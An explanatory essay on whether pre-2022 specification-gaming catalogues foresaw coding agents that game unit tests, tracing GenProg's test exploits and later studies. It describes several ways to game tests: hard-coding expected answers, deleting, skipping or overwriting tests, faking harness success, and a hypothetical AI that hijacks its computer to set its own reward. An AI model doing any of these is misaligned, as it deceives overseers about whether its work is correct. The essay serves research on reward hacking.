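# Did the specification-gaming lists made before 2022 foresee coding agents that game their unit tests?

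## What the question is and what would count as foreseeing it

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving what its designer wanted. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes the course. When the objective is a reward or score used to train or evaluate a system, researchers also call it reward hacking. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna began a public list of such cases in April 2018, and two years later Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put the total at around 60 in *Specification gaming*. Below, "catalogue" means a published list of this sort, mainly Krakovna's but also the lists it drew on.

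Coding agents, which came after the lists, are language models that edit files and run commands over many steps to complete a programming task. Some of them gamed the tests that check their work by writing the expected answers straight into the program, or by deleting or overwriting the tests. The question is whether anyone predicted this in print before it happened. A list of old exploits tends to look prophetic after almost any new one, so it is easy to answer too generously. A fair answer depends on what a test measures, which act is at issue, and what sort of statement counts as a prediction.

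### Unit tests as a score

A unit test is a small automatic check that a piece of code gives the expected result on a given input. Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of Google's software engineering handbook, gives the example of a test that runs a calculator program to subtract 5 from 2 and compares the answer with −3. Google uses the term only for tests of narrow scope, such as those of a single class or method. Hundreds or thousands of tests together make up a test suite. Another program, the test harness, runs the suite and determines whether the code passed. In an example from the manual for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing framework, the harness runs three small tests, then prints the number it ran and "OK".

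A human programmer uses that report mainly as a warning that something is broken. It can also serve as a target, because a test suite reduces a program's behaviour to a single pass or fail, or to the share of tests passed, and a computer can search for programs that raise that share.

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe GenProg, their tool for automated program repair. It imitates evolution to search for a change to a buggy program that makes the program's tests pass. GenProg produces variants of the program by random mutation and by crossover, which combines parts of two variants. The tests are its only standard of correctness. It runs them on each variant, keeps the variants with the best results as parents of the next round, and stops when one passes every test, including those that exposed the bug.

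Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the code, where evolutionary search changes the code itself. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding agent this way at Microsoft Research. The agent makes eight separate attempts at each task, and the grading tests decide which of them succeed. The training program then compares each attempt's reward R with the average for the eight:

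advantage = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + 0.000001)

Suppose that two attempts pass and six fail, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure (the real system also penalises length). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. If one of the two passed by a trick, its steps get the same +1.7 as they would in an honest pass. Kim and colleagues hide the grading tests from the agent, which makes some tricks harder, but the calculation still doesn't account for how an attempt passed.

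### Tests as a partial specification

A finite set of tests specifies what a program must do only on the tested inputs, so the programs that pass include all the correct ones and also many wrong ones. Correct programs are sure to pass only if the tests themselves are sound, and sometimes they are not. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examines tests so strict that they reject correct work. On the tasks where two AI judges suspected over-strict tests, 61% of the patches (proposed code changes) that had failed only the evaluation tests passed a relaxed version of them. The wrong programs that pass are the ones that matter for gaming.

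Suppose a function should return True for even numbers and False for odd ones, and its tests check 2, 4 and 7. One program checks whether division by 2 leaves a remainder. Another returns True for 2 and 4 and False for everything else. Both pass all three tests. On the integers from 1 to 100, the second program is correct for the 50 odd numbers and for 2 and 4, or 52 in total. A program that always returns False passes only one test, yet it is correct for 50. A search that moves from always returning False to the second program raises its test score from one third to full marks but gains only two correct answers out of 100.

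There are 2^100 ways to assign True or False to those hundred integers. The three tests leave 2^97 of them, about 1.6 × 10^29, and only one of these is correct for every integer. Each additional test halves the number that remain. Nobody writes a test for every input, and for most real programs it would be impossible.

A higher score can even mean a worse program. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁ be the score that the search can see and J₂ the one that the designer cares about. The pair is hackable if there are two policies (for present purposes, two programs) π and π′ such that

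J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The even-number tests meet this condition. A program π that is wrong only about 2 passes 2 of the 3 tests and is right on 99 of 100 integers. A program π′ that returns True only for 2 and 4 passes all 3 tests but is right on only 52 of the 100 integers. If we select by test score, we choose π′.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use plainer terms for the same gap. The ideal specification is what the designer wants (tell even from odd), the design specification is what the designer wrote down (three tests), and the revealed specification is what the system does.

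This problem also occurs in real software. Tests are partial by nature, as Le Goues and colleagues point out, so it is always possible to write a program that passes them but does not generalise. Researchers call this overfitting to tests, and usually measure it with held-out tests, which the code's author, human or machine, neither sees nor is scored on while working. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) reports on patches that a language model wrote for real faults in open-source software. Of 229 patches that passed a set of machine-written tests, 50 (21.8%) failed the projects' own tests. Passing hidden tests does not guarantee that a patch is correct either. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) compared such patches with formal specifications that cover every permitted input, and found counterexamples to about a quarter of the patches that had passed every hidden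 test.

Overfitting is weak evidence of how the code came about, because an honest attempt that misses an unusual case overfits too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) held out 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents. Some legitimate solutions failed one held-out test because they were slow or had missed an edge case, while three solutions that relied on a shortcut passed both the visible and the held-out tests. In the even-number example, if one held-out number is chosen at random from the remaining 97, the two-number program fails on it slightly less than half the time, since it passes on any odd number. With three held-out numbers, it fails on at least one about seven times in eight.

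### Four acts

A model can game a test suite in several ways, which did not all become possible at once. A model that only outputs a function can hard-code the answers the tests expect. Deleting a test file requires access to the file system, which an agent has but a plain text-completion model doesn't. If we treated these acts as one, we could mistake a forecast of one for a forecast of another.

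Special-casing, or hard-coding, is writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) defines it in nearly these terms and lists it separately from modifying or disabling the tests. Gabor and colleagues also include code that looks up the answers in the test file when it runs. They put heuristic solutions in a separate category, such as a program that solves small cases properly but returns a fixed answer for all large ones. Heuristic solutions overfit, but it is a matter of judgement whether they are gaming or just a poor best effort.

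The other three acts are forms of test tampering. A system may delete or empty the tests or the files that hold their answers. It may also mark tests to be skipped, which has the same effect. The Python manual shows an example in which the harness skipped all four tests, and the last line of the report still begins with "OK". But a system may delete tests without gaming them. In six of the *EvilGenie* runs, Google's Gemini agent deleted the testing script even though its solution was correct, probably because training had taught it to clean up its own test files.

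Overwriting leaves a test in place but changes what it requires, or changes the harness that applies it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) instead puts changes to tests and expected outputs, including skips, in one category and changes to the harness and its settings in another. Researchers also disagree about whether the outcome matters. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any edit to the test files as reward hacking, even if the submitted code is correct, but does not count reading them. A definition based on the act is more practical for dating when it first occurred, provided that the report makes clear what the edit was for.

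Finally, a program can leave the test files unchanged and make the harness report success without a real run. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes submissions that end the test process before it checks anything, or turn failures into passes when the harness writes its report.

| Act | What it looks like in the even-number example | Do held-out tests expose it? |
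|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | The program returns True for 2 and 4 only | Yes, once they include another even number |
| Deleting or emptying | The system removes the tests on 2 and 4, and "always False" passes the one that remains | Yes, if the code is wrong |
| Overwriting | The system changes the expected answers for 2 and 4 to False, and "always False" passes 3 of 3 | Yes, if the code is wrong |
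| False report of success | The harness announces a pass before it has compared any answers | Often not, since the same trick can work on unseen tests |

### Recorded cases, general warnings and explicit forecasts

Published statements about specification gaming come in three grades. One is the recorded case, which is a report that a system gamed its specification, with no claim about future systems. Catalogue entries are normally recorded cases.

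A general warning is a prediction that future AI systems will exploit their objectives, with no mention of code or tests. Krakovna and colleagues gave one in 2020, writing that specification problems would probably become harder as systems grew more capable. They added that a very advanced system could hijack the computer it runs on and set its own reward to a high value. That is similar in structure to overwriting a test file, but a reader in 2020 could not have learned from it that the problem would appear in programming tools or that the objective would be a suite of unit tests. In December 2021, Rudner and Toner warned that machine learning systems would keep following the letter of their instructions and not the spirit, but they did not mention programming either.

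An explicit forecast is a statement, made before anyone had observed the behavior, that models which write code will special-case their tests or tamper with them.

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar distinction. In the early literature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a consequence of a theory was a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Predictivism is the view that predictions support a theory more than accommodations do. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who pretends to have predicted a result that she had only accommodated. The pretence seems to matter to the standing of her results, and a natural explanation is that accommodation gives a theory less support. By contrast, *Prediction and accommodation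 revisited* defends an account on which whether the theory or the evidence came first makes no difference to how well the evidence confirms the theory.

That dispute concerns how far the evidence supports a theory, such as the theory that strong optimisers exploit weak objectives. Every case in a catalogue supports it to some degree, whatever its date. Foresight, however, depends on the order of events. A later case can fit a catalogue perfectly without the catalogue having predicted anything. The broader a warning is, the more events will confirm it. Cases involving a boat, a robot arm and a test file would all confirm the claim that AI systems exploit their objectives, so the claim gave readers little basis for expecting one rather than another.

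A forecast of an act counts only if it appeared in print before the first report of a language model doing that act. This rule applies to each of the four acts separately, so a statement can be too late for special-casing but early enough for overwriting tests. A forecast still counts if other kinds of software, including GenProg's descendants, had already done the act, but it is less impressive because it was easier to make.

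The sentence that makes the forecast needs its own date, because web pages and preprints change after they first appear. The Stanford entry dates from July 2018 but had a substantive revision in September 2022. *EvilGenie* first appeared in November 2025, and its May 2026 version covers newer models. Catalogues that accept new entries for years raise the same difficulty. An entry added after the first report of an act cannot count as a forecast of it, however early the catalogue began.

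## 2009 to 2020: program-repair software that gamed its tests

Software was gaming test suites well before language models could write usable programs. The clearest records come from automated program repair, a research field that grew quickly after 2009. In a 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer counted 15 papers on the subject for 2009 and 30 for 2012. Weimer had helped create the repair tool GenProg, and in the talk he openly listed ways it had gamed its tests. Some of those incidents later appeared in the specification-gaming lists.

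### From a buggy program to a patch

In *Current Challenges in Automatic Software Repair*, Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer explain GenProg using a real fault in nullhttpd, a 5,575-line web server. Browsers send a server GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit data. A POST request includes the length of its data, and nullhttpd used that length without checking it. An attacker could send a negative length to make the server write past the memory it had set aside, and could thereby crash the server or take control of it.

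GenProg requires at least one test that the original program fails, to demonstrate the fault. For nullhttpd, this test sends a malicious POST request and checks whether the server is still running. The original program passes the other tests, which check functions that a repair must preserve, such as returning the page index.html. GenProg runs the tests on the original program and records which statements each one executes to decide where to make changes.

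GenProg then creates a population of random patches. Each patch is a list of edits, and each edit deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program, or replaces a statement with such a copy. GenProg never writes a new statement. Its designers relied on the observation that code that is wrong in one place is often right in another. In nullhttpd, a different function already contains the missing check, a line that stops processing if the length is zero or less. Copying that line into the POST code repairs the fault.

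GenProg scores each patch by a weighted sum of the tests it passes, called its fitness:

fitness = a × (initially passing tests that still pass) + b × (initially failing tests that now pass)

The weight b is normally larger than a, which steers the search towards patches that remove the fault. A program that does not compile scores zero. Suppose a is 1, b is 10, and nullhttpd has five tests of GET requests and one test of the attack.

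| Version of nullhttpd | GET tests passed | Survives the attack? | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | No | 5 |
| Answers no requests at all | 0 | Yes | 10 |
| POST support removed | 5 | Yes | 15 |
| Length check added | 5 | Yes | 15 |

With these weights, a server that does nothing scores twice as high as the original. Removing POST support scores as high as the correct repair, so the scoring doesn't favour either one. The search is probably more likely to find the removal by chance, because a deletion only requires picking the right statement to remove, while an insertion requires picking both the right place and the right statement to copy.

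GenProg pairs high-scoring patches at random, cuts each parent's list of edits at a random point and swaps the pieces to make two offspring. It then adds one random edit to every parent and offspring. To save time, it scores most patches on all the initially failing tests but only a random sample of the others, then runs the full suite on those that score best. If the search finds no repair, it stops at a time limit, which was 12 hours in the largest trial. A final step can remove unneeded edits from the patch.

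### What GenProg did to its tests

The nullhttpd example is real. In GenProg's earliest days, it had five tests for the server, which covered requests such as GET index.html, and GenProg removed the POST function. According to Weimer, adding a sixth test was enough to produce a high-quality repair. In the example above, a test that submits a valid form would leave the score for removing the function at 15 points and raise the correct repair's score to 16.

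MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in sorted order. The repaired program always output an empty list, which passed because it has no items out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same items as the input.

In another incident, a version of GenProg that edits assembly or binary code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs, tampered with its tests. The tests compared the program's output, in your-output.txt, with the correct answers in trusted-output.txt. GenProg's repair deleted trusted-output.txt and output nothing, so the harness had no answers to compare against and detected no errors.

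GenProg also tried to repair faults in the PHP interpreter, the program that runs code written in the PHP programming language. Its patch made the interpreter crash every time, yet the harness recorded a pass. Weimer blamed a mismatch in how PHP's own test harness and GenProg's wrapper around it interpreted the number that Unix reports when a program ends. The upper eight bits of that number hold an exit code, with zero for success, and the lower eight bits record whether a crash ended the program.

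Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, later traced the fault to a single line of the wrapper, which discarded the lower eight bits of the test's status number and accepted the patch if the rest were zero. An ordinary failure with exit code 1 gives 256, which becomes 1 and counts as a failure. A segmentation fault, a crash caused by accessing memory the program may not use, gives 11 on Linux, which becomes 0 and counts as a pass. A deeper flaw was that the script that ran PHP's tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter. A patch could therefore change the verdict by breaking the script.

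GenProg also produced programs that slept forever. The harness detected infinite loops by measuring processor time, and a sleeping program uses almost none. Other variants killed the command shell that had launched them, or used up memory until Linux shut down GenProg. Some sent the developers so much email that Amazon's cloud service warned them about spam. Weimer did not suggest that these last three behaviors raised a program's score. One would expect them from random edits to programs with free use of a computer.

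Weimer compared repair software to a whining child who gets into the bath as told but does not wash, because nobody mentioned washing. The comparison fits the result better than the process. The child knows what baths are for, but GenProg had no model of what a test is and could not tell an answer file from any other file. It made random edits and received a score. If an edit happened to destroy the answers and the score went up, selection kept it. The exploits needed only a flaw in the tests and a way for random changes to reach it.

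Because GenProg only rearranged code that the program already contained, it had little chance of writing out a list of inputs and expected answers. Weimer's incidents include no such special-casing, and no case where GenProg rewrote a test's expected result.

### The 2018 retelling

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), published five years after the keynote, collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, chosen from 90 submissions. It describes three of the five main incidents. The account is first-hand, since the co-authors include Weimer and two other GenProg researchers, Stephanie Forrest and Eric Schulte.

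| Incident | Closest of the four acts | In the 2018 paper? |
|---|---|---|
| POST support removed | None: overfitting by removing a feature | No |
| Sorting program outputs an empty list | None: overfitting to a test of the wrong property | Yes |
| trusted-output.txt deleted | Deleting the answers | Yes, in more detail |
| PHP interpreter always crashes | False report of success | No |
| Program sleeps forever | None: evades a check for infinite loops | Yes |

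The two accounts differ most on the deleted file. In the keynote, one repair deletes the answers and outputs nothing. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted all the answer files when it ran, and the harness then gave full marks to it and all its peers. Most of the top scorers had therefore not tampered with anything, and the scores didn't show which program had. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer for the episode, which would place it about three years before the keynote.

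Lehman and colleagues also changed the emphasis, presenting the incidents as examples of evolution's creativity and writing of its "creative mischief". Weimer had presented them as lessons about poor tests and careless integration, under the motto "Garbage In, Garbage Out". Their account makes for better stories, but it leaves out the PHP crash, the keynote's closest parallel to an attack on the harness itself.

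### Three questions for any test

Weimer proposed that anyone who writes tests for repair software should ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass each test. A test that requires only that the program finish within ten seconds fails this check, because an empty program and a crashing one both finish at once. A test that accepts any output without a particular bad string also fails, because a program that prints nothing will pass it.

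These questions catch only tests that require too little of any program. They would have exposed the sorting test, the misread crashes and the check that sleeping programs evaded. They would not have prevented the removal of nullhttpd's POST function, because an empty program fails a test that requests index.html. They also would not have prevented the deletion of trusted-output.txt, because an empty program fails the comparison for as long as the file exists. A program with hard-coded answers would pass even a test that had satisfied Weimer on all three points.

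Weimer put the general lesson as a formula:

repair quality = min(technique, test suite)

On this view, a better search cannot produce better repairs than the tests allow. The even-number example suggests that the formula is, if anything, too optimistic, because a stronger search can produce a worse program.

### How many of the repairs were real

The keynote's incidents were anecdotes, which didn't show whether gaming was rare or normal. In 2012 GenProg's creators had reported repairs for 55 of 105 faults in eight open-source C programs, with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and more than 10,000 tests. Qi and colleagues obtained all 414 patches behind that claim, applied them, recompiled the programs and compared their output with the correct output.

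Only 110 of the 414 patches, about 27%, gave correct output even on the inputs in GenProg's own tests. For 37 of the 55 supposedly repaired faults, no patch did. The harness had accepted the other patches because many tests checked what Qi and colleagues call a weak proxy, something easier than the output itself. In libtiff, a library for handling images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0. As a result, 137 of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted were wrong. Qi and colleagues understood that libtiff's own developers had written those scripts. Of the 28 supposedly fixed PHP faults, only 5 had a patch that gave correct output on the test inputs.

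Qi and colleagues examined the 110 passing patches one by one and found that only 5 were correct. Those 5 repaired 2 of the 105 faults. For each wrong patch, they produced a test that exposed the error. They also found that 104 of the 110 were equivalent to a single change that removed functionality, either by deleting a statement or block or by inserting an early return or exit.

This usually happened when only the failing test used the faulty feature. Removing the feature made that test pass without making any other test fail. Some patches had serious effects. One left gzip, a compression tool, unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which restored an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

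Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair tool that can only remove functionality. It can force a condition to be always true or always false, insert an early return, or delete a statement. It tries these changes in a fixed order on the 500 statements most likely to be involved in the fault, and accepts a patch that gives the correct output for every tested input. On the same 105 faults, Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 and correct patches for 3. GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. AE, a successor to GenProg that searches in a fixed order instead of at random, got the same results as Kali.

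The comparison slightly favored Kali, because GenProg had searched with the faulty harness and could stop at a false pass, while Kali had the corrected version. The result is still damaging, because Kali cannot add any logic and did at least as well as tools that can. Deleting code alone could achieve most of the success that the tests had measured.

Kali's correct patches show that deleting code is sometimes the right fix. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) describes one such patch, for a PHP function that compares parts of strings. Kali changed a condition so that it could never be true, and PHP's developers had fixed the fault by removing the same condition. Ginelli and colleagues also studied code-removal patches across nearly 2,000 failed builds of Java software. They found that removing code often does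 not fix the fault, but that such a patch can alert developers to a gap or an error in their tests.

Weimer reported that better tests solved the problem for nullhttpd and the sorting program. Qi and colleagues tried this on a larger scale. They corrected the harness, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran every search that had produced a wrong patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two faults, all of them wrong. After two more tests ruled those out, it found no patches.

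They offer two explanations. The correct repair may not be among the rearrangements GenProg can make. Another system, with a wider choice of edits, could reach correct patches for 20 of the faults, but GenProg could reach only 3 of those patches. Alternatively, the search may be too close to random. Most faults had only one failing test, so a program one edit away from a repair scored no better than the original, and the score could not guide the search. Either way, stronger tests stopped GenProg from gaming them but did not help it find correct repairs. One more test was enough for nullhttpd, perhaps because the missing check was already in the program.

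The study first appeared at the software-testing conference ISSTA, which in June 2025 recognized it as a most influential paper and gave Qi and colleagues a plenary talk.

### Held-out tests

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, a second 2015 study, by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured overfitting without judging patches by hand. It used 998 faulty programs that students had submitted in an introductory C course. The six assignments were small, such as finding the median of three numbers or counting the syllables in a word. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and the researchers generated the other, mostly by machine, to exercise every branch of a correct solution.

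They gave the instructor's tests to the repair tools and held out the machine-generated ones. GenProg made 20 attempts at each of 778 faulty programs with each of four different amounts of the instructor's suite, a total of 62,240 runs. It found a patch in about 26% of the runs and for about 60% of the programs. Every patch passed all the tests that GenProg had used. On the held-out tests, the median patch passed 75% and the average was 68.7%. TrpAutoRepair, a similar tool that uses random search instead of evolution, had the same median and an average of 72.1%.

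The tools produced better patches when they had more of the instructor's tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools improved it little and were about as likely to break something as to fix it. Overfitting became much worse when Smith and colleagues swapped the suites and used the machine-generated tests to guide the repairs. Those tests covered every branch of the code, but they were no substitute for tests that a person had written from the requirements.

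The students knew how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed but could not see the tests. Their final programs also overfitted, and the repair tools did no worse. Since honest attempts could overfit, the study's figures measure how far a passing score could be trusted, not how often the tools exploited the tests.

Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, used the same student assignments but compared the patches with formal specifications of correct behaviour. A bug-finding program searched for inputs on which a patch violated its specification. With the original tests, one repair tool produced four patches for an assignment on extracting the digits of a number, and none was correct. When the researchers added 1,024 tests, one for each whole number from −512 to 511, the tool still produced two patches,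 both wrong. GenProg and three other tools were considerably more likely to produce a false repair than a real one.

### When deleting a feature is acceptable

GenProg's creators never accepted that a patch that only deletes code is always a failure. In their early overview, Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer noted that seven of 16 early patches only deleted code, and argued that this need not harm a program because the deleted code might have been a mistake. They repeated the argument in their 2025 retrospective with two examples.

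One GenProg patch was for OpenLDAP, a directory server that attackers could disable with a specially made request. The patch removed a faulty loop that checked very large request tags, the numbers that identify types of request. The official repair kept the loop. GenProg's version could handle only tags up to 127, but OpenLDAP defines just 30, so the two patches behave identically in practice.

The other example is a web server with a serious security hole in PHP's function for replacing text. GenProg closed the hole but also disabled single-character replacements. The researchers tested the patch on recorded traffic that included 12,000 PHP requests, and the share of responses that differed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Le Goues and colleagues conclude that removing a feature may be acceptable when the security hole is severe and nobody is available to repair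 it properly. They also consider it too strict to count a patch as correct only if it matches the developers' own.

This is a reasonable point, since a server's operator may well prefer losing a rarely used function to leaving the machine open to attack. But the operator has to know what was lost, and tests that didn't detect the loss can't provide that information. The researchers found out only because they had the traffic record. The argument also doesn't cover the false passes, because a PHP interpreter that always crashes is useless whatever score the harness gave it.

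### What these researchers expected of later systems

In 2013, Weimer proposed that program-repair researchers measure the quality of their test suites or generate better ones, and that they agree on common benchmarks. Weimer also asked the audience to imagine something like the PHP crash happening at a company and to consider who would be responsible. This practical warning about deploying repair software did not extend beyond program repair.

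Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer looked further ahead in an overview from about the same time. They imagined a future GenProg that would write whole programs from scratch, perhaps starting from a small set of tests and evolving the tests together with the program. Elsewhere in the overview, they call measuring correctness by tests alone crude and possibly misleading, and they recommend held-out tests as a check on patches. However, they don't mention the danger that software writing programs from scratch would game its tests, although they had seen GenProg do so. They treated fully automated programming as a distant technical goal.

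Qi and colleagues came closer to a general claim about automatic programming. They argued that a weak test suite may suit human developers, who understand the program and want a correct result, but does not suit a system that generates patches automatically. Their argument applies equally to GenProg and to a language model that writes patches, and OpenAI's researchers cited the paper in 2021 when they introduced Codex, an early code-writing model. The argument is more specific than a general warning because it concerns code and tests, but it is not an explicit forecast that later systems would hard-code answers or tamper with tests.

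In their discussion, Lehman and colleagues connected their anecdotes to AI safety and used the term reward hacking. They advised researchers to look for ways an agent could exploit a harmless-looking design. The advice covers any reward function and does not mention systems that write code.

The closest description of special-casing is in *Automated Program Repair*, a 2019 review article in *Communications of the ACM*. Its example is a function that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. A repair tool could satisfy the tests with a program that returns "equilateral" for sides of 1, 1 and 1, "isosceles" for 2, 2 and 3, and so on for each tested input. Coding models later hard-coded answers in exactly this way. However, the article presents the example as deliberately extreme and reports that the repair tools of the time more commonly overfitted by disabling or deleting features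 that had few tests. Researchers had therefore described special-casing in print, but as a teaching example rather than something they expected to see.

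## What the lists of 2018 to 2021 recorded and what they left out

Two of the GenProg incidents reached a much wider audience in 2018, when AI researchers and bloggers were collecting examples of specification gaming from across the field. The best-known list includes both incidents, along with dozens of cases from computer games, simulated robots and artificial life.

### How the lists were made

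Stuart Armstrong, who writes about risks from AI, posted one of the earlier lists, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, on an internet forum to prompt thought about how AI systems could misbehave. It had only a few cases, including a program that paused Tetris so it could never lose. Readers added others. One reader had seen a timetabling program that was set to minimise students' trips between two school buildings. The user had forgotten to enter distances for a cafeteria, so the program treated it as zero metres from everywhere and "teleported" the students through it.

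Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, came to the subject through a popular story about a neural network that was meant to find tanks in photographs but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that this probably never happened and recommends warning people with true stories, preferably about systems with the wrong objective. It then gives a long list of such stories. In February 2018 the research group AI Impacts published another list, *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions*, which it described as highly incomplete.

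For their paper on digital evolution, Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. They sorted the ones they chose into four groups: badly specified measures of fitness, exploited bugs, legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations, and parallels with biology. Only the first two groups concern gaming. The third includes a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The researchers had asked for a way to walk without the robot's feet touching the ground, though they had thought it impossible.

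*Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) announced a master list on 2 April 2018, combining the scattered collections. The list opened with 30 entries and a public form for submitting more. Krakovna put the descriptions into a common format and accepted only behaviour that was clearly a hack, not just a poor solution.

The list quickly became popular. In August, Simonite (2018) wrote about it in Wired and interviewed one of its contributors, the Google researcher Catherine Olsson, who also kept a private collection. Janelle Shane introduced general readers to the subject in "When algorithms surprise us", a post on her blog AI Weirdness, where she explained that in machine learning an algorithm finds its own solution by trial and error. In April 2020, when the list had about 60 entries, Krakovna and colleagues presented a selection with animated clips on DeepMind's website.

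### What the spreadsheet contains

A complete copy of the spreadsheet survives in a public code repository under the title *Specification Gaming Examples*. It has 62 entries from 52 original sources, the oldest from 1983 and the newest from 2021. Only one source is later than 2019, so the list mostly describes AI from before large models could write code.

The copy is probably from 2022 or later, because its header links to a separate list of examples of goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this problem from specification gaming. A late copy is useful here because it should contain nearly everything Krakovna had accepted by the end of 2021.

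The credits show how much the list drew on earlier collections. Fourteen entries cite Lehman and colleagues, either as the source or as where a contributor found the case. Ten credit Branwen and two credit Armstrong. Anonymous users submitted four entries through the form.

Going by the descriptions, 30 entries are about reinforcement learning and 25 are about evolutionary algorithms. Of the other seven, three are about PlayFun, a program that plays old Nintendo games, two are about the 1980s discovery program Eurisko, one is about an image converter and one is about computer-controlled ships in a space game. The table groups the same entries by what the system exploited.

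| What the system exploited | Reinforcement learning | Evolutionary algorithms | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, score or rules as written | 16 | 7 | 4 | 27 |
| An error in a game, a simulator or a learned model of the world | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| A human judge or a model trained to judge | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The test set-up, the scoring records or the hardware | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 30 | 25 | 7 | 62 |

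Some entries fit more than one row. A pinball agent, for instance, scored without limit by nudging the table, which a real machine would have stopped. That could count as a flaw in the rules or as an inaccurate simulation.

The boat race, Coast Runners, is typical of the largest row. The agent's designers gave it points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled to hit the same blocks again and again.

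Krakovna and colleagues blame this on reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards on the way to a goal so that the agent has something to learn from before it first succeeds. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best. There is a known way to prevent this: give each state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent only for changes in it. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, the payment for a step from s to s′ is

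F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

These rewards add up to zero around any closed loop. Those in another entry, about a simulated bicycle, did not. Its designers rewarded progress towards a target but did not penalise movement away from it, and the bicycle learned to ride in circles. At one point per metre, a lap that took it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back would earn 10 points. With a potential that fell by one point for each metre from the target, the bicycle would lose those 10 points on the way back and finish the lap with zero.

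The boat race illustrates specification gaming well, but the way it worked has little in common with what coding agents later did. A test suite has no equivalent of the boat's loop, because a program cannot collect more points by passing the same test twice.

The aircraft entry describes a typical physics glitch. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software for stopping planes on an aircraft carrier. A landing plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a slow search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the force exceeded the largest number the simulator could store and rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. The real force would have destroyed the plane and killed the pilot, but the simulator recorded no stress on either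 and gave the landing a perfect score.

The third example is a simulated robot hand whose reward came from human judgements of its behaviour. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it looked to the judge as if it were holding the object. A stricter formula for the reward would not have helped, because the judge could not tell from the camera view whether the hand was holding the object.

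### The two entries about code and tests

Only two of the 62 entries concern software that changes programs to pass tests, and both are about GenProg. One describes the sorting program that always output an empty list, and the other describes the deletion of trusted-output.txt, the file of correct answers. Both entries cite Weimer's 2013 keynote as the original source and credit Lehman and colleagues. The second also credits a contributor, James Koppel.

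The spreadsheet leaves out the rest of the evidence from program repair, including the web server that lost its POST function, the PHP interpreter whose crashes counted as passes, and the programs that slept forever. It also omits the two 2015 studies that measured the problem, by Qi and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues. A reader of the list would have seen test gaming as two odd incidents, although there was already published evidence that it was the usual outcome for one widely known tool.

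The deleted-file entry was on the list early. Boing Boing, a popular blog, quoted it in an article on the spreadsheet, almost certainly in about November 2018, in the same words as the surviving copy. The article credits the blogger Jason Kottke for the link. Kottke's post, *How AI Agents Cheat*, appeared no later than 12 November 2018, when another blog quoted it under the same title (*How AI Agents Cheat*, 2018). Kottke's selection and Boing Boing's share several entries, including one that had disappeared from the list by the time of the surviving copy. The empty-list example was circulating even earlier, since a reader of the technology site Slashdot (2018) cited it in a March discussion of the evolution paper.

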